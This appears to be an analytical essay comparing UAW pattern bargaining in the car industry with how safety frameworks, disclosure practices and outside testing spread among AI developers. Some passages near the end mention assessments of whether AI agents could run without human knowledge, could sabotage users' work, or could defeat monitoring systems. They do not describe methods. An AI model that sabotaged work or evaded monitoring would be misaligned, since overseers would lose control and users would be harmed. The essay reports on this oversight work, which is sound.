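Imports are a better explanation for Chrysler's first concessions than the factories that foreign brands ran in the United States, which supplied less than 2% of the market in 1980 and can hardly have been the cause. Imports' share of car sales jumped from 18% in 1978 to 26.5% in 1980, when petrol prices soared and buyers wanted smaller cars. Detroit's share then held at around 72% until 1996, and the carmakers' pattern recovered during those years. That share fell again once foreign companies began to compete in minivans, pickups and sport utility vehicles, which had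 been keeping Detroit's sales up.

Klier attributes much of the decline to the quality of Detroit's cars and its dependence on large vehicles, and cites an estimate that petrol prices may account for up to half of the loss between 2002 and 2007. High wages were probably not the main reason. A Ford vice president once said, "We could cut wages in half and still be uncompetitive." Whatever the cause, the union lost bargaining power because a smaller part of the industry employed its members.

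Identical contracts also stopped producing identical costs. Marshall and Merlo cite a study of steelmakers that paid very different amounts for pensions and health insurance under the same terms because their workforces differed greatly in age. The steelworkers' union responded by trying to equalize total labour costs across companies instead of wages. This kept the aim of preventing competition over labour costs, but it made the pattern harder to check because contracts list wages but not a company's total labour cost.

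### The cuts of 2003 to 2009

In 2003 the union negotiated with all three companies at once instead of settling with a target first. The Mackinac Center welcomed the change because it let the union deal with each carmaker's weaknesses. Labour then cost the Detroit companies about $1,000 more per vehicle than it cost their foreign-owned competitors. The new contracts froze basic wages for two years. In 2005 the union reopened its contracts with GM and Ford to limit what the two companies would owe for retirees' health care, but it made no similar deal with Chrysler.

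In 2007 the three carmakers' contracts again followed a common pattern, this one made up of union concessions. The contracts introduced a "second tier" of new workers, who started at about $14 an hour, roughly half what existing workers earned, and got no traditional pension or retiree health care. The companies also moved the whole cost of retirees' health care into an independent trust, which they funded.

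The second tier created a new difference in labor costs between the carmakers, even though they had signed the same wage scale. At the 2007 rates of $14 and $28 an hour, a company with 20% of its workers on the lower tier, as GM had by 2015, would pay an average of $25.20 an hour, and one with 45%, like Fiat Chrysler, would pay $21.70. On a car that takes 30 hours of labor to build, the difference would be $105.

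During the financial crisis, the federal government rescued GM and Chrysler on condition that they became cost-competitive with the foreign-owned plants, which meant closing a gap of about $10 an hour. The union accepted further cuts at all three companies, including Ford, which had not taken a bailout. It gave up cost-of-living increases, a holiday and the lump sums it had won in 2007. The carmakers' average labour cost fell from an estimated $78 an hour in 2007 to $56 in 2009, but the top production wage stayed at $28. Most of the saving came from new workers, retirees and benefits.

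By 2011 the non-union plants set the standard and the unionized companies tried to match it, according to Moberg's *In Auto Negotiations, UAW Will Likely Continue Move Away From Setting Standards*. By then, Detroit's executives were rejecting the idea of a pattern agreement.

### The 2023 strikes

When the contracts expired in mid-September 2023, the union struck all three carmakers at once for the first time, but only at selected plants. By October 6, about 25,000 of its nearly 150,000 members at the companies were on strike. Strike pay for them cost $12.5 million a week, and at that rate the union's strike fund could have lasted more than a year.

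The union could also punish or reward each company separately. *Why the UAW's tough bargaining stance is working* (Masters, 2023) explains that the union set the carmakers against one another by setting a series of deadlines and adding plants to the strike at whichever company had made too little progress. Ford raised its pay offer from about 15% before the strike to 26% by October 3. Three days later, GM agreed to give workers at its electric-vehicle battery plants the same terms as other workers, which neither Ford nor Stellantis had yet done. Ford was thus ahead on pay and GM on battery plants, and the union could press the other two companies to match each advance.

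Ford reached a tentative agreement on October 25, Stellantis on October 28 and GM on October 30. All three agreements had the same main terms: an immediate 11% raise, the return of cost-of-living increases, an end to the second tier and a shared expiry date in 2028, according to Axios' *UAW nabs its biggest win in decades*. General raises totaled 25% over the life of the contracts.

The three companies had only 39% of the market that year, so a union can evidently still impose a pattern on a few profitable companies when most of the industry is outside it. Whether those companies can afford the pattern for long depends more on what their competitors outside it pay workers.

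### Raises at the non-union plants

The labour historian Nelson Lichtenstein told Axios that Tesla and the Japanese carmakers would have to raise wages whether or not their workers joined the union. Within weeks, Toyota announced raises of about 9% for most of its American factory workers, Honda announced 11%, and Hyundai promised 25% by 2028.

Honda's raise exactly equalled the immediate raise in the Detroit contracts, and Hyundai's exactly equalled the contracts' total raise over the same period. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because the companies had an obvious motive to match the union's raises. The union had said it would use the long contracts to organize Tesla and the foreign-owned plants, and workers who already have the raise have less reason to vote for a union.

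However, a company might match a rival's pay just to keep its workers from leaving for better-paid jobs. Prices had risen quickly since 2021, manufacturers were short of workers, and some of these companies would have given a raise that winter anyway. Those pressures could explain why the companies gave raises, but a deliberate match better explains why they chose 11% or 25%. It is harder to tell whether they feared the union or losing staff. Hyundai's plants were in Alabama and Georgia, far from most of Detroit's factories, so fear of the union is somewhat more likely in its case.

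The raises did not stop the organizing. Workers at Volkswagen's Tennessee plant voted to join the UAW in April 2024, although the company had also raised pay. A month later, Mercedes-Benz workers in Alabama voted against joining. Companies without a union contract had matched the union's pay for a time but had not accepted its terms, so they could still set their next raise themselves.

The union's three main employers built 9.9 million vehicles in the United States in 1994, five times as many as foreign-owned plants did. In 2024 they built 4.6 million and the foreign-owned plants 4.87 million, according to ITIF. In 2026 the union is about halfway through the contracts it won in 2023. Unless it organizes more of the foreign-owned plants before April 2028, it will begin its next round of bargaining with most of the country's car production outside its main contracts.

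### Conditions that kept the pattern in place

The pattern was strongest when the companies bound by it sold nearly all the cars. The strength of a similar pattern in another industry therefore depends partly on how much of the market belongs to companies that have not accepted the terms, and how easily new companies could enter. Even if the companies bound by the terms hold most of the market today, newcomers that avoid the costs could weaken the pattern.

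The companies also had to be able to afford the same terms, or the union had to be able to make exceptions without giving up the common standard. In 1982 the tyre maker Uniroyal agreed in advance to accept whatever B.F. Goodrich and the rubber workers' union settled on, less $18.3 million a year. An exception leaves the standard intact for other companies if its size is fixed or if the parties keep to an end date. Chrysler's exception grew for two years, and its rivals then asked for exceptions too.

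The pattern depended on the union being able and willing to strike a company that refused it. The government's terms in 2009 barred the UAW from striking until 2015. The carmakers were making large profits again by 2011, but that year's contracts gave no raise to workers hired before 2007. The companies' ability to pay was evidently not enough without the threat of a strike. In 1982 the union could have threatened one, since its right to strike would have returned that September, but it bargained early because it feared for its members' jobs.

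From the 1950s until 1979 the three companies' contracts expired together, which also helped sustain the pattern because none could wait a year to see how the others fared. When Chrysler agreed to restore equal pay in 1985, it insisted on a contract that expired a year after Ford's and GM's. Its negotiator called the later date vital because it would let the company tailor future contracts to its own needs.

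## How safety frameworks spread among AI developers

AI developers first had a shared deadline, like the carmakers' common expiry date, in May 2024. At an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks. In the first three months of 2025, the number of companies with a framework rose from at most five to twelve, and the latest count is still twelve.

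### The order of adoption

Anthropic published the first framework, but the idea came from METR, then called ARC Evals. At the time, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the approach. ARC Evals published its own explanation a week after Anthropic's policy took effect.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy takes effect |
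| 26 September 2023 | ARC Evals explains the idea behind such policies |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework; sixteen companies sign the Seoul pledge |
| By March 2025 | Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia publish frameworks; xAI publishes a draft |
| August 2025 | xAI replaces its draft with a full framework |

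The companies that had joined by March 2025 are a mixed group. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are among the world's largest technology companies, and xAI belongs to Elon Musk. Naver is a South Korean internet company, G42 is based in Abu Dhabi, Cohere sells language models to businesses, Magic builds coding models and Nvidia makes chips. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) is the source for the date of xAI's full framework. It is part of a safety index that the nonprofit publishes twice a year.

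METR already listed all twelve companies with safety frameworks in March 2025. That November, an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least twelve and reported that the number had more than doubled during the year. So at most five companies had a framework at the start of 2025, and at least seven of the twelve frameworks must have appeared between January and March. The count then stayed at twelve. METR listed the same companies in December 2025, and GovAI counted Anthropic and eleven others in 2026.

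The sixteen signatories kept their promise unevenly. Thirteen of them had no framework when they signed. As of December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* showed that seven of these had published one. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. The other four, which had published nothing, were Mistral, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai.

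Four more companies signed the pledge late, and the UK government added them to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, just before the French summit. Two of them, the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax, had not published a framework by December either.

### What the followers copied

The Seoul pledge specified what a developer's safety framework should cover. In AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories commit to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, explain how they will keep risks below them, and describe what they will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, they promise not to develop or deploy the model at all.

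In August 2024 METR identified nine elements that the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind safety frameworks had in common, and it later checked nine newer frameworks for the same elements. The first three frameworks contain all nine elements by definition, so only the newer frameworks provide evidence of whether the elements spread.

| Element | Later frameworks with it, March 2025 (of 9) | December 2025 (of 9) |
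|---|---|---|
| Plans for updating the policy | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability | 7 | 9 |
| Deployment safeguards | 8 | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 8 | 8 |
| Capability thresholds | 6 | 6 |
| Timing of evaluations | 6 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 5 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting development | 4 | 5 |
| Tests that bring out a model's full abilities | 4 | 4 |

All nine followers say they will update their policy and have someone oversee it, which takes a company little effort. Only five say when they would stop developing a model, and only four promise to try hard to bring out everything a model can do when they test it. Alexander found something similar in Detroit in the 1950s, where small employers that departed from the car contracts most often left out the pension.

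The followers also differ a lot from one another. Meta, G42 and Microsoft include all nine elements, Amazon eight, Magic seven and xAI six. Naver and Nvidia include five and Cohere four. Naver and Cohere signed the pledge at Seoul, yet neither has capability thresholds. That doesn't prove they broke the pledge, because it lets companies define thresholds by other means, such as estimates of risk. But four signatories (Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI) have no conditions for halting development, although the pledge explicitly covers development.

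Altogether, the followers' frameworks included 57 of a possible 81 elements in March 2025 and 62 in December, after six additions and one removal. Some of this apparent slow convergence may come from METR reading the same documents more generously the second time, since three of the additions belong to Nvidia and Cohere, for which METR's index shows no revision.

Two frameworks can also share an element but give it quite different content. In late 2025 Anthropic's policy listed cyberattacks as a subject for further investigation but had no formal threshold for them, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon all had one. These companies can't have copied the threshold from Anthropic, which went about two years without adopting one from them.

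OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on persuasion. OpenAI's original framework tracked the risk that a model could be unusually good at changing people's minds, but the version it adopted in April 2025 did not. Five months later, Google DeepMind added thresholds for "harmful manipulation". By contrast, when GM and the union revised their contract in May 1953, Ford made the same changes within three days and Chrysler within five.

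*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives a rough measure of how much AI developers could still copy from one another. It calculates that a company would score 54% if, on each criterion, it adopted the best practice already in use at any of the twelve companies assessed. The median score is about 18%. If good terms spread among AI developers as wages did among carmakers, the gap between the two scores should be small.

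### A biological threshold in three frameworks

Almost every framework covers biological weapons, so the companies would be most likely to have settled on a common term there. The table compares the versions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had in force in late 2025, using the passages METR collected.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the model helps | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Novices with a basic relevant background | Small groups with low or moderate skill |
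| What it helps them do | Make or obtain biological and similar weapons, and deploy them | Create known biological or chemical threats | Succeed at the complex laboratory work behind known weapons |
| Compared with what | Online resources of 2023 (in the text METR quoted in March 2025) | Tools available in 2021 | Whether the model would "uniquely enable" the attack |
| Required response | A higher standard of both deployment safeguards and security | No release until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk; security controls during development | If the company cannot mitigate the risk, it stops development |

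The three companies' entries in the first two rows are so similar that they seem to be worried about the same kind of person, someone with some scientific training who could not make a weapon alone. Their entries differ in the last two rows.

Suppose each company trains an equally capable model that would let a biology graduate make a known pathogen she could not have made with the internet of 2021 or 2023, and a rival has already released a model that gives the same help. Anthropic's new model would cross the threshold, because Anthropic does not compare it with the rival's model. Anthropic said in 2024 that its safeguards would then include controls on who gets access, real-time filters on requests and answers, slower monitoring for misuse that the filters missed, and a rapid response to new ways of getting round them.

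OpenAI's model also crosses the threshold, since its baseline is even older. OpenAI cannot release the model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, but the company decides what is sufficient, so it might satisfy the rule with weaker or stronger filters than Anthropic's.

Meta could reach a different conclusion. With the rival's model available, Meta's model arguably does not "uniquely" enable the attack, so it would not reach the critical threshold at which Meta might have to stop development. Meta might still have to apply some safeguards under its lower thresholds, which depend on how much help the model gives. But because the word "uniquely" makes the critical threshold depend on marginal risk, a competitor's carelessness can make the most severe response in Meta's framework less likely.

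xAI's threshold measures how often a model refuses, whereas the other companies' thresholds measure what a model could do if it didn't refuse. xAI will deploy a model if it answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on an internal test of biology and chemistry. A model that could teach the graduate everything she needs would therefore pass if it refused 96 questions out of 100. This is the most precise number in any of these biological thresholds, and an outsider with the questions could check it in an afternoon.

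The car contracts also had local differences, but by the spring of 1953 Ford and Chrysler both paid a cost-of-living allowance of 24 cents. These four frameworks contain nothing as easy to match from one company to another.

### Companies that stayed outside

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assessed nine leading developers on evidence up to 3 June. It found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek, and recommended that Mistral publish one. Mistral and Z.ai had promised at the Seoul summit to publish theirs by February 2025, so both were sixteen months overdue by June 2026. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed that pledge.

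In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Zhipu, signed a Chinese pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared its text with the Seoul pledge and found the language very similar and in places identical. He therefore thinks the Seoul pledge directly inspired it. In both, companies promise red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and openness about what models can and cannot do.

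The Chinese text covers data security and open-source models in more detail than the Seoul pledge, but it leaves out the red lines, which are central to that pledge. Once again, the most demanding term failed to spread. Singer suggests that the Chinese government wanted AI to boost the economy and did not want to appear to be starting another crackdown on technology companies.

Later Chinese pledges have not filled the gap. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that companies renewed the commitments at a Shanghai conference in 2025, with slightly more emphasis on severe risks, but that DeepSeek did not take part. It also reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed at Seoul had done what they promised. In February 2026, thirteen Chinese companies signed further commitments on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, according to *AI Safety in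 China #26*.

The closest Chinese counterpart to a safety framework comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. It published a framework for severe risks in 2025 with Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, and tested Chinese and foreign models against it, partly with software from the British government's AI institute. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updated the assessment. The laboratory can assess a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, but its framework does not bind either company.

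Chinese developers also take safety measures without a published framework. In August 2026 Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks of further testing because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A framework might have required the same delay, but outsiders would also have known beforehand what result would make it longer. Headlines from Concordia AI in October mention a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on cyber offence for Kimi, Moonshot's AI model, neither of which is a published framework.

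One of these companies, Z.ai, publishes the weights of a model close to the American frontier in hacking ability, so anyone with enough hardware can run it without the safeguards that an American developer would apply. The non-union car plants put similar pressure on the carmakers' bargaining pattern by selling close substitutes made under different labor terms.

### Why the frameworks resemble one another

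DiMaggio and Powell's three routes to similarity (coercion, imitation and shared professional standards) all seem to have operated here, at different times.

The evidence for imitation comes mostly from the first nine months. OpenAI followed Anthropic after three months and Google DeepMind after eight, when no law required a framework. Anthropic says it influenced both companies, and *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the 2026 rewrite of the policy, says the same. The timing is consistent with this, but both companies may already have been working on something similar.

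METR is a strong candidate for a shared source of these frameworks. *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies* defined a responsible scaling policy as one stating which capabilities a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue. Nearly every framework since has had the same basic structure. METR also offers companies help with their policies, and says it has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

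If METR's direct contact with companies mattered, its partners' frameworks should contain more of METR's nine elements than other companies' frameworks do. Among the companies from which METR did not draw the elements, the partners Meta and Amazon have 8.5 on average, and the other seven followers have 6.4. This difference fits the prediction, but two companies are too few to prove much, and Microsoft and G42 have all nine elements without being listed as partners. METR can also influence companies through its publications, which any company can read.

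Staff who move between companies could have carried the same ideas. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had also worked at OpenAI. This is DiMaggio and Powell's professional route, and it could well explain why the early frameworks share a vocabulary of evaluations and thresholds. It explains the frameworks at Naver or G42 much less well. The effect of staff movement is also hard to separate from imitation, since a company that wants to copy a rival's policy may start by hiring someone who worked on it.

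Summits best explain the timing. At least seven frameworks appeared in the three months around the summit deadline, and no later count has found more than twelve in total. By then, the companies with frameworks included a Korean internet firm, a chipmaker and an Abu Dhabi conglomerate. These companies hardly compete with one another, so rivalry is unlikely to have moved them all at once, but a government deadline could have. Governments had no way to punish a company that refused, but a company that depends on their goodwill may not want to arrive at a summit without having kept its promise.

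The summits, though, built on earlier proposals. The British government was already advocating "responsible capability scaling" before Seoul. In reply, Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the company's own policy and said it would like all frontier developers to adopt one. The Seoul pledge then adopted the same combination of thresholds, safeguards and conditions for stopping. Most likely, ARC Evals supplied the idea, Anthropic showed that a company could work under it, and governments turned it into a pledge with a deadline. Without government involvement, imitation might have spread the frameworks only among the few developers that watch one another most closely.

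The prospect of legislation probably mattered more later. The early frameworks came before the statutes, and GovAI points out that lawmakers in California and elsewhere built on those frameworks. By 2026 the Future of Life Institute was linking fuller frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. METR's influence now overlaps with the law's too, because its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that any company may copy, draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Companies that use the template will have similar frameworks because of a regulator, even if they have had no contact with one.

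Mistral does not fit well with explanations based on the summits or the law. It signed the Seoul commitments, is based in France, which hosted the summit set as the deadline, and operates under European rules. If government pressure were enough to make developers publish safety frameworks, Mistral should have been among the first to do so.

In China the government's role is more direct. A ministry guides the industry alliance that organized the 2024 commitments, and Singer notes that the alliance's earlier pledges foreshadowed Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs may therefore be preparing for regulation. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) adds that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as compliance, while the authorities focus on controlling content. If so, most of these companies will publish a framework when the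 government asks for one, regardless of what Anthropic does.

### The frameworks as a pattern

Anthropic is clearly the first mover. Its rivals took time to follow, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind were both faster than Ford, which took more than two years to accept GM's wage formula. The Seoul signatories had nine months to produce a framework, and seven of the thirteen that needed one eventually did.

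The frameworks do much worse on sameness of terms, partly because the original kept changing. A car contract fixed its main terms for years, so a follower knew what it had to match. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4 by November 2026. That was the ninth version in a little over three years, and the fifth in 2026 alone. Some of the changes were small clarifications, but others replaced central terms, including the promise to pause, so a rival that had copied the 2023 text would no longer match Anthropic.

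Refusing to publish a safety framework has had very minor consequences. The Seoul pledge contains no penalty, and the visible consequence for Mistral was last place in the Future of Life Institute's index. Publishing a framework made only a slight difference in that index. The institute gave xAI, which has a framework, a D for safety frameworks, and gave Z.ai and Alibaba, which don't, a D minus. It attributes the two Chinese companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation. By comparison, Chrysler's refusal to fund its pensions in 1950 led to a strike of about 100 days.

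Compliance is hard to check, partly because companies report on themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) recorded xAI's framework as substantially implemented, based on the company's answer to a survey. Half a year later, the institute's reviewers found that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision. The two findings may refer to different things, but the survey answer alone would have misled a reader.

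Safety commitments can include terms that can be checked. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations at least every three months, and in October 2024 the company reported that it had completed its most recent round three days late. It also admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these lapses, since outsiders would probably never have known about them. It then extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed testing. Under a union contract, workers would have complained if a raise came three days late, and the employer could not have changed the pay date without going back to the union.

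## How disclosure and outside testing spread

Outsiders can learn of lapses like Anthropic's late tests only if the developer publishes what it found or lets someone else look. Most developers now publish something about their models, though some publish much more than others. They have been slower to let in outside testers, and have usually kept some control over the terms of the testing.

### System cards and missing reports

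OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic published a similar document with Claude 2 that July. That month, seven companies promised the White House that they would report publicly on their new models' abilities, limits and safety tests. Eight more signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that by the end of 2024, all sixteen had published something about what their models could do.

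The practice of publishing risk tests has spread less widely among developers than that of publishing capability tests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the flagship models of thirteen developers. Twelve had published capability tests, but only Anthropic, OpenAI, IBM and AI21 Labs had tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Good capability scores help sell a model, while publishing a risk may help someone sue the developer.

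Even OpenAI, an early adopter, released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Goldman and Kahn add that some companies had published safety reports months after a release, or not at all.

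Whether GPT-4.1 broke OpenAI's promise to the White House depends on what "the current industry frontier" means. The promise covered models more powerful than that frontier and gave GPT-4 as an example of it. If the frontier is fixed at the time OpenAI signed, the promise covers GPT-4.1, which was better than the GPT-4 of 2023. If the frontier moves, a company can release any number of models just behind the best one without reporting on them. OpenAI did not do this routinely, and by early 2026 it had published a system card, or an addendum to an earlier one, for several variants of GPT-5, including versions for coding.

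A system card can also mention a subject without revealing much about it. OpenAI's card for its o3 and o4-mini models listed the sources of their training data as public information and information from partners, users, and human trainers. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a scoring project at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, still gave OpenAI no point for disclosing how it acquires data.

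Companies keep changing models after they publish the card. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine providers on how well they disclose such changes. The providers averaged 44.4% of the available points. Meta scored lowest, with 8 points, and OpenAI highest, with 23. All thirteen developers in Wan and colleagues' sample keep a public change log, so developers evidently find it easier to keep a log than to record every important change in it.

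### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and promised a new one every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which usually covers one model, a Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal model that could add significant risk. It also explains why the company decided to go ahead.

The August edition ran to 186 pages. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) he changed his mind because Anthropic was volunteering a good deal that outsiders had not known, some of it worrying.

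In March, GovAI wrote that no other frontier developer did this in a structured way, and hoped others would start. No rival appears to have done so by early December. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, is the nearest counterpart. It argues that companies should have to write structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

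That could be stricter than Anthropic's rule, because requiring a document before training continues could stop the training, while a periodic report mostly explains decisions the company has already made. But OpenAI has published only initial guidelines and says it is still working on a framework.

Nine months is a short time to judge by, since Ford took more than two years to adopt GM's wage formula. If a rival starts publishing such reports, it may also be hard to tell whether the rival is following Anthropic, because rules in California and Europe already call for similar information.

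### What outside testers could see and do

By the end of 2024, only two of the sixteen White House signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models, according to Wang and colleagues. The institute and its British counterpart tested new models from both companies late that year. The two institutes could report their findings but could not block a model's release.

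By 2026 the US government was intervening more forcefully. At the government's request, OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" to allow time to assess its capabilities, then released it to the public on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #77*, 2026). In June the Commerce Department had ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute. That order relied on export controls, which apply whether or not a developer has agreed to testing.

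Private testers have no such power, but some now get extensive access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covered the four weeks to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to a wide range of non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. The companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR calls this an improvement on earlier arrangements.

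Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could also leave the pilot for any reason without METR telling the public. It could have details removed, and METR mentioned a removal only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says its work depends on good relations with the companies, and that this affected its judgement. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

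In 2023 the UAW used each carmaker's concessions to press the others. A tester that avoids comparing companies gives up that kind of pressure. But companies that expected METR to rank them might have refused to take part.

The pilot was not tied to any release, so METR had none to block. Its reviews of Anthropic's reports came too late to block a release. METR (2026) read an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work of the people using it, and published a review on 12 March, a month after the report. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the first Risk Report on AI automating research. Both times METR also reviewed planned changes to Anthropic's text, so the reviews may have improved the reports. But Anthropic still chose the evidence and made the argument, and METR criticized it.

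METR has probably helped outside testing of AI agent monitoring spread from Anthropic to OpenAI. An Anthropic employee started a project in which METR tried to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR said it would like to do similar work with other companies, and it now also lists a test of OpenAI's monitoring.

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models, an exchange that *OpenAI and Anthropic conduct cross-company AI safety evaluations* (2025) called rare. The models were already on the market, so the results could not have delayed a launch. A rival knows where to look for faults and has a commercial reason to find them. But each company also knows that the other is testing its models, which may encourage both to soften their criticism. There is little sign that other developers have joined in.

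OpenAI has since begun to write terms for its testers. In September 2026 it published four areas that it wants outside assessors to examine and seven principles for how they should work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The principles include time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Security researchers often give software companies similar notice because publishing a flaw early can help attackers, but the delay also gives a company some control over when bad news appears. In November, OpenAI began hosting assessors from four organizations (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

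### The Transparency Index

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) introduced a way to measure whether AI developers become more open over time. It scores each developer out of 100, with one point for each piece of information the developer discloses, from the sources of its training data to its handling of misuse.

| Edition | Developers scored | Source of the information | Average score | Highest score |
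|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers' search of public material | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports from the developers | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from 7 developers, researchers' search for 6 | 41 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the researchers asking developers for more information. They contacted 19 developers, and *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) scored the 14 that supplied reports. On average, these developers disclosed new information on 16.6 of the 100 points. The average also left out companies that refused to take part, which were probably less open.

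The fall of 17 points in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers rewrote the test. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine stayed the same. Some became stricter. A developer could once earn a point for a clear but incomplete description of its model's abilities, but now it had to list those it had specifically trained the model to have. The sample also changed, because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and the last two got only 14 points each.

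Comparing each company's 2024 and 2025 scores removes the effect of the newcomers. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Stricter questions could easily account for a loss of 2 to 6 points, but they can hardly explain why Meta lost so much more than Amazon. Mistral's fall is harder to interpret, because it supplied its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, when researchers had to search for the information. But Anthropic also stopped supplying a report, and its score fell only 5 points. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had once given. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its 2024 model but not its 2025 one.

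The distribution of scores is better evidence of whether openness spreads. IBM scored 95, so at least a company with IBM's business can disclose almost everything the index covers. Yet Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry association called the Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that the large companies want to avoid a low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, a very open company puts little pressure on its rivals, because they need only avoid ranking near the bottom.

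Companies within the group are more alike. Anthropic disclosed everything that OpenAI did except rewards for people who report flaws and rules for keeping users' data, and it disclosed other things as well. This overlap could come from the two companies watching each other or from their having similar staff and customers.

The index measures openness, so a company with a dangerous model can still score well. It also gives every point the same weight. In the 2025 edition, 34 points concerned data, computing power and other inputs, while only five concerned the model's risks and the developer's tests for them. A company could gain several points by publishing its energy and water use without revealing anything about its model's biological weapons risks.

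### Scoring the White House promises

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence that each of the sixteen companies had done what it promised. They accepted only material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company earned a yes on 53% of the questions. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%, while Apple scored 13%.

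The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights. Eleven of the sixteen had published no adequate evidence that they did this, and scored zero. The study gives the average score for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The individual results fit the lower figure. Three companies scored two-thirds and the remaining two must have scored one-third, which makes the average across all sixteen 16.7%.

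The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of the companies made no models that produce either, so they met most of the terms without doing anything. Among the eight that did, the average was 84%. A count of signatures would not have shown this, just as a count of companies with safety frameworks does not show that Meta's framework has nine common elements and Cohere's has four.

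The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Companies that join a pattern late might well make the same promise and do less to keep it. But some of the later signatories, such as Salesforce and Palantir, mainly sold business software, and a promise to guard model weights means less to a company that develops few models. Wang and colleagues think the commitments already fitted the first group's ordinary business better.

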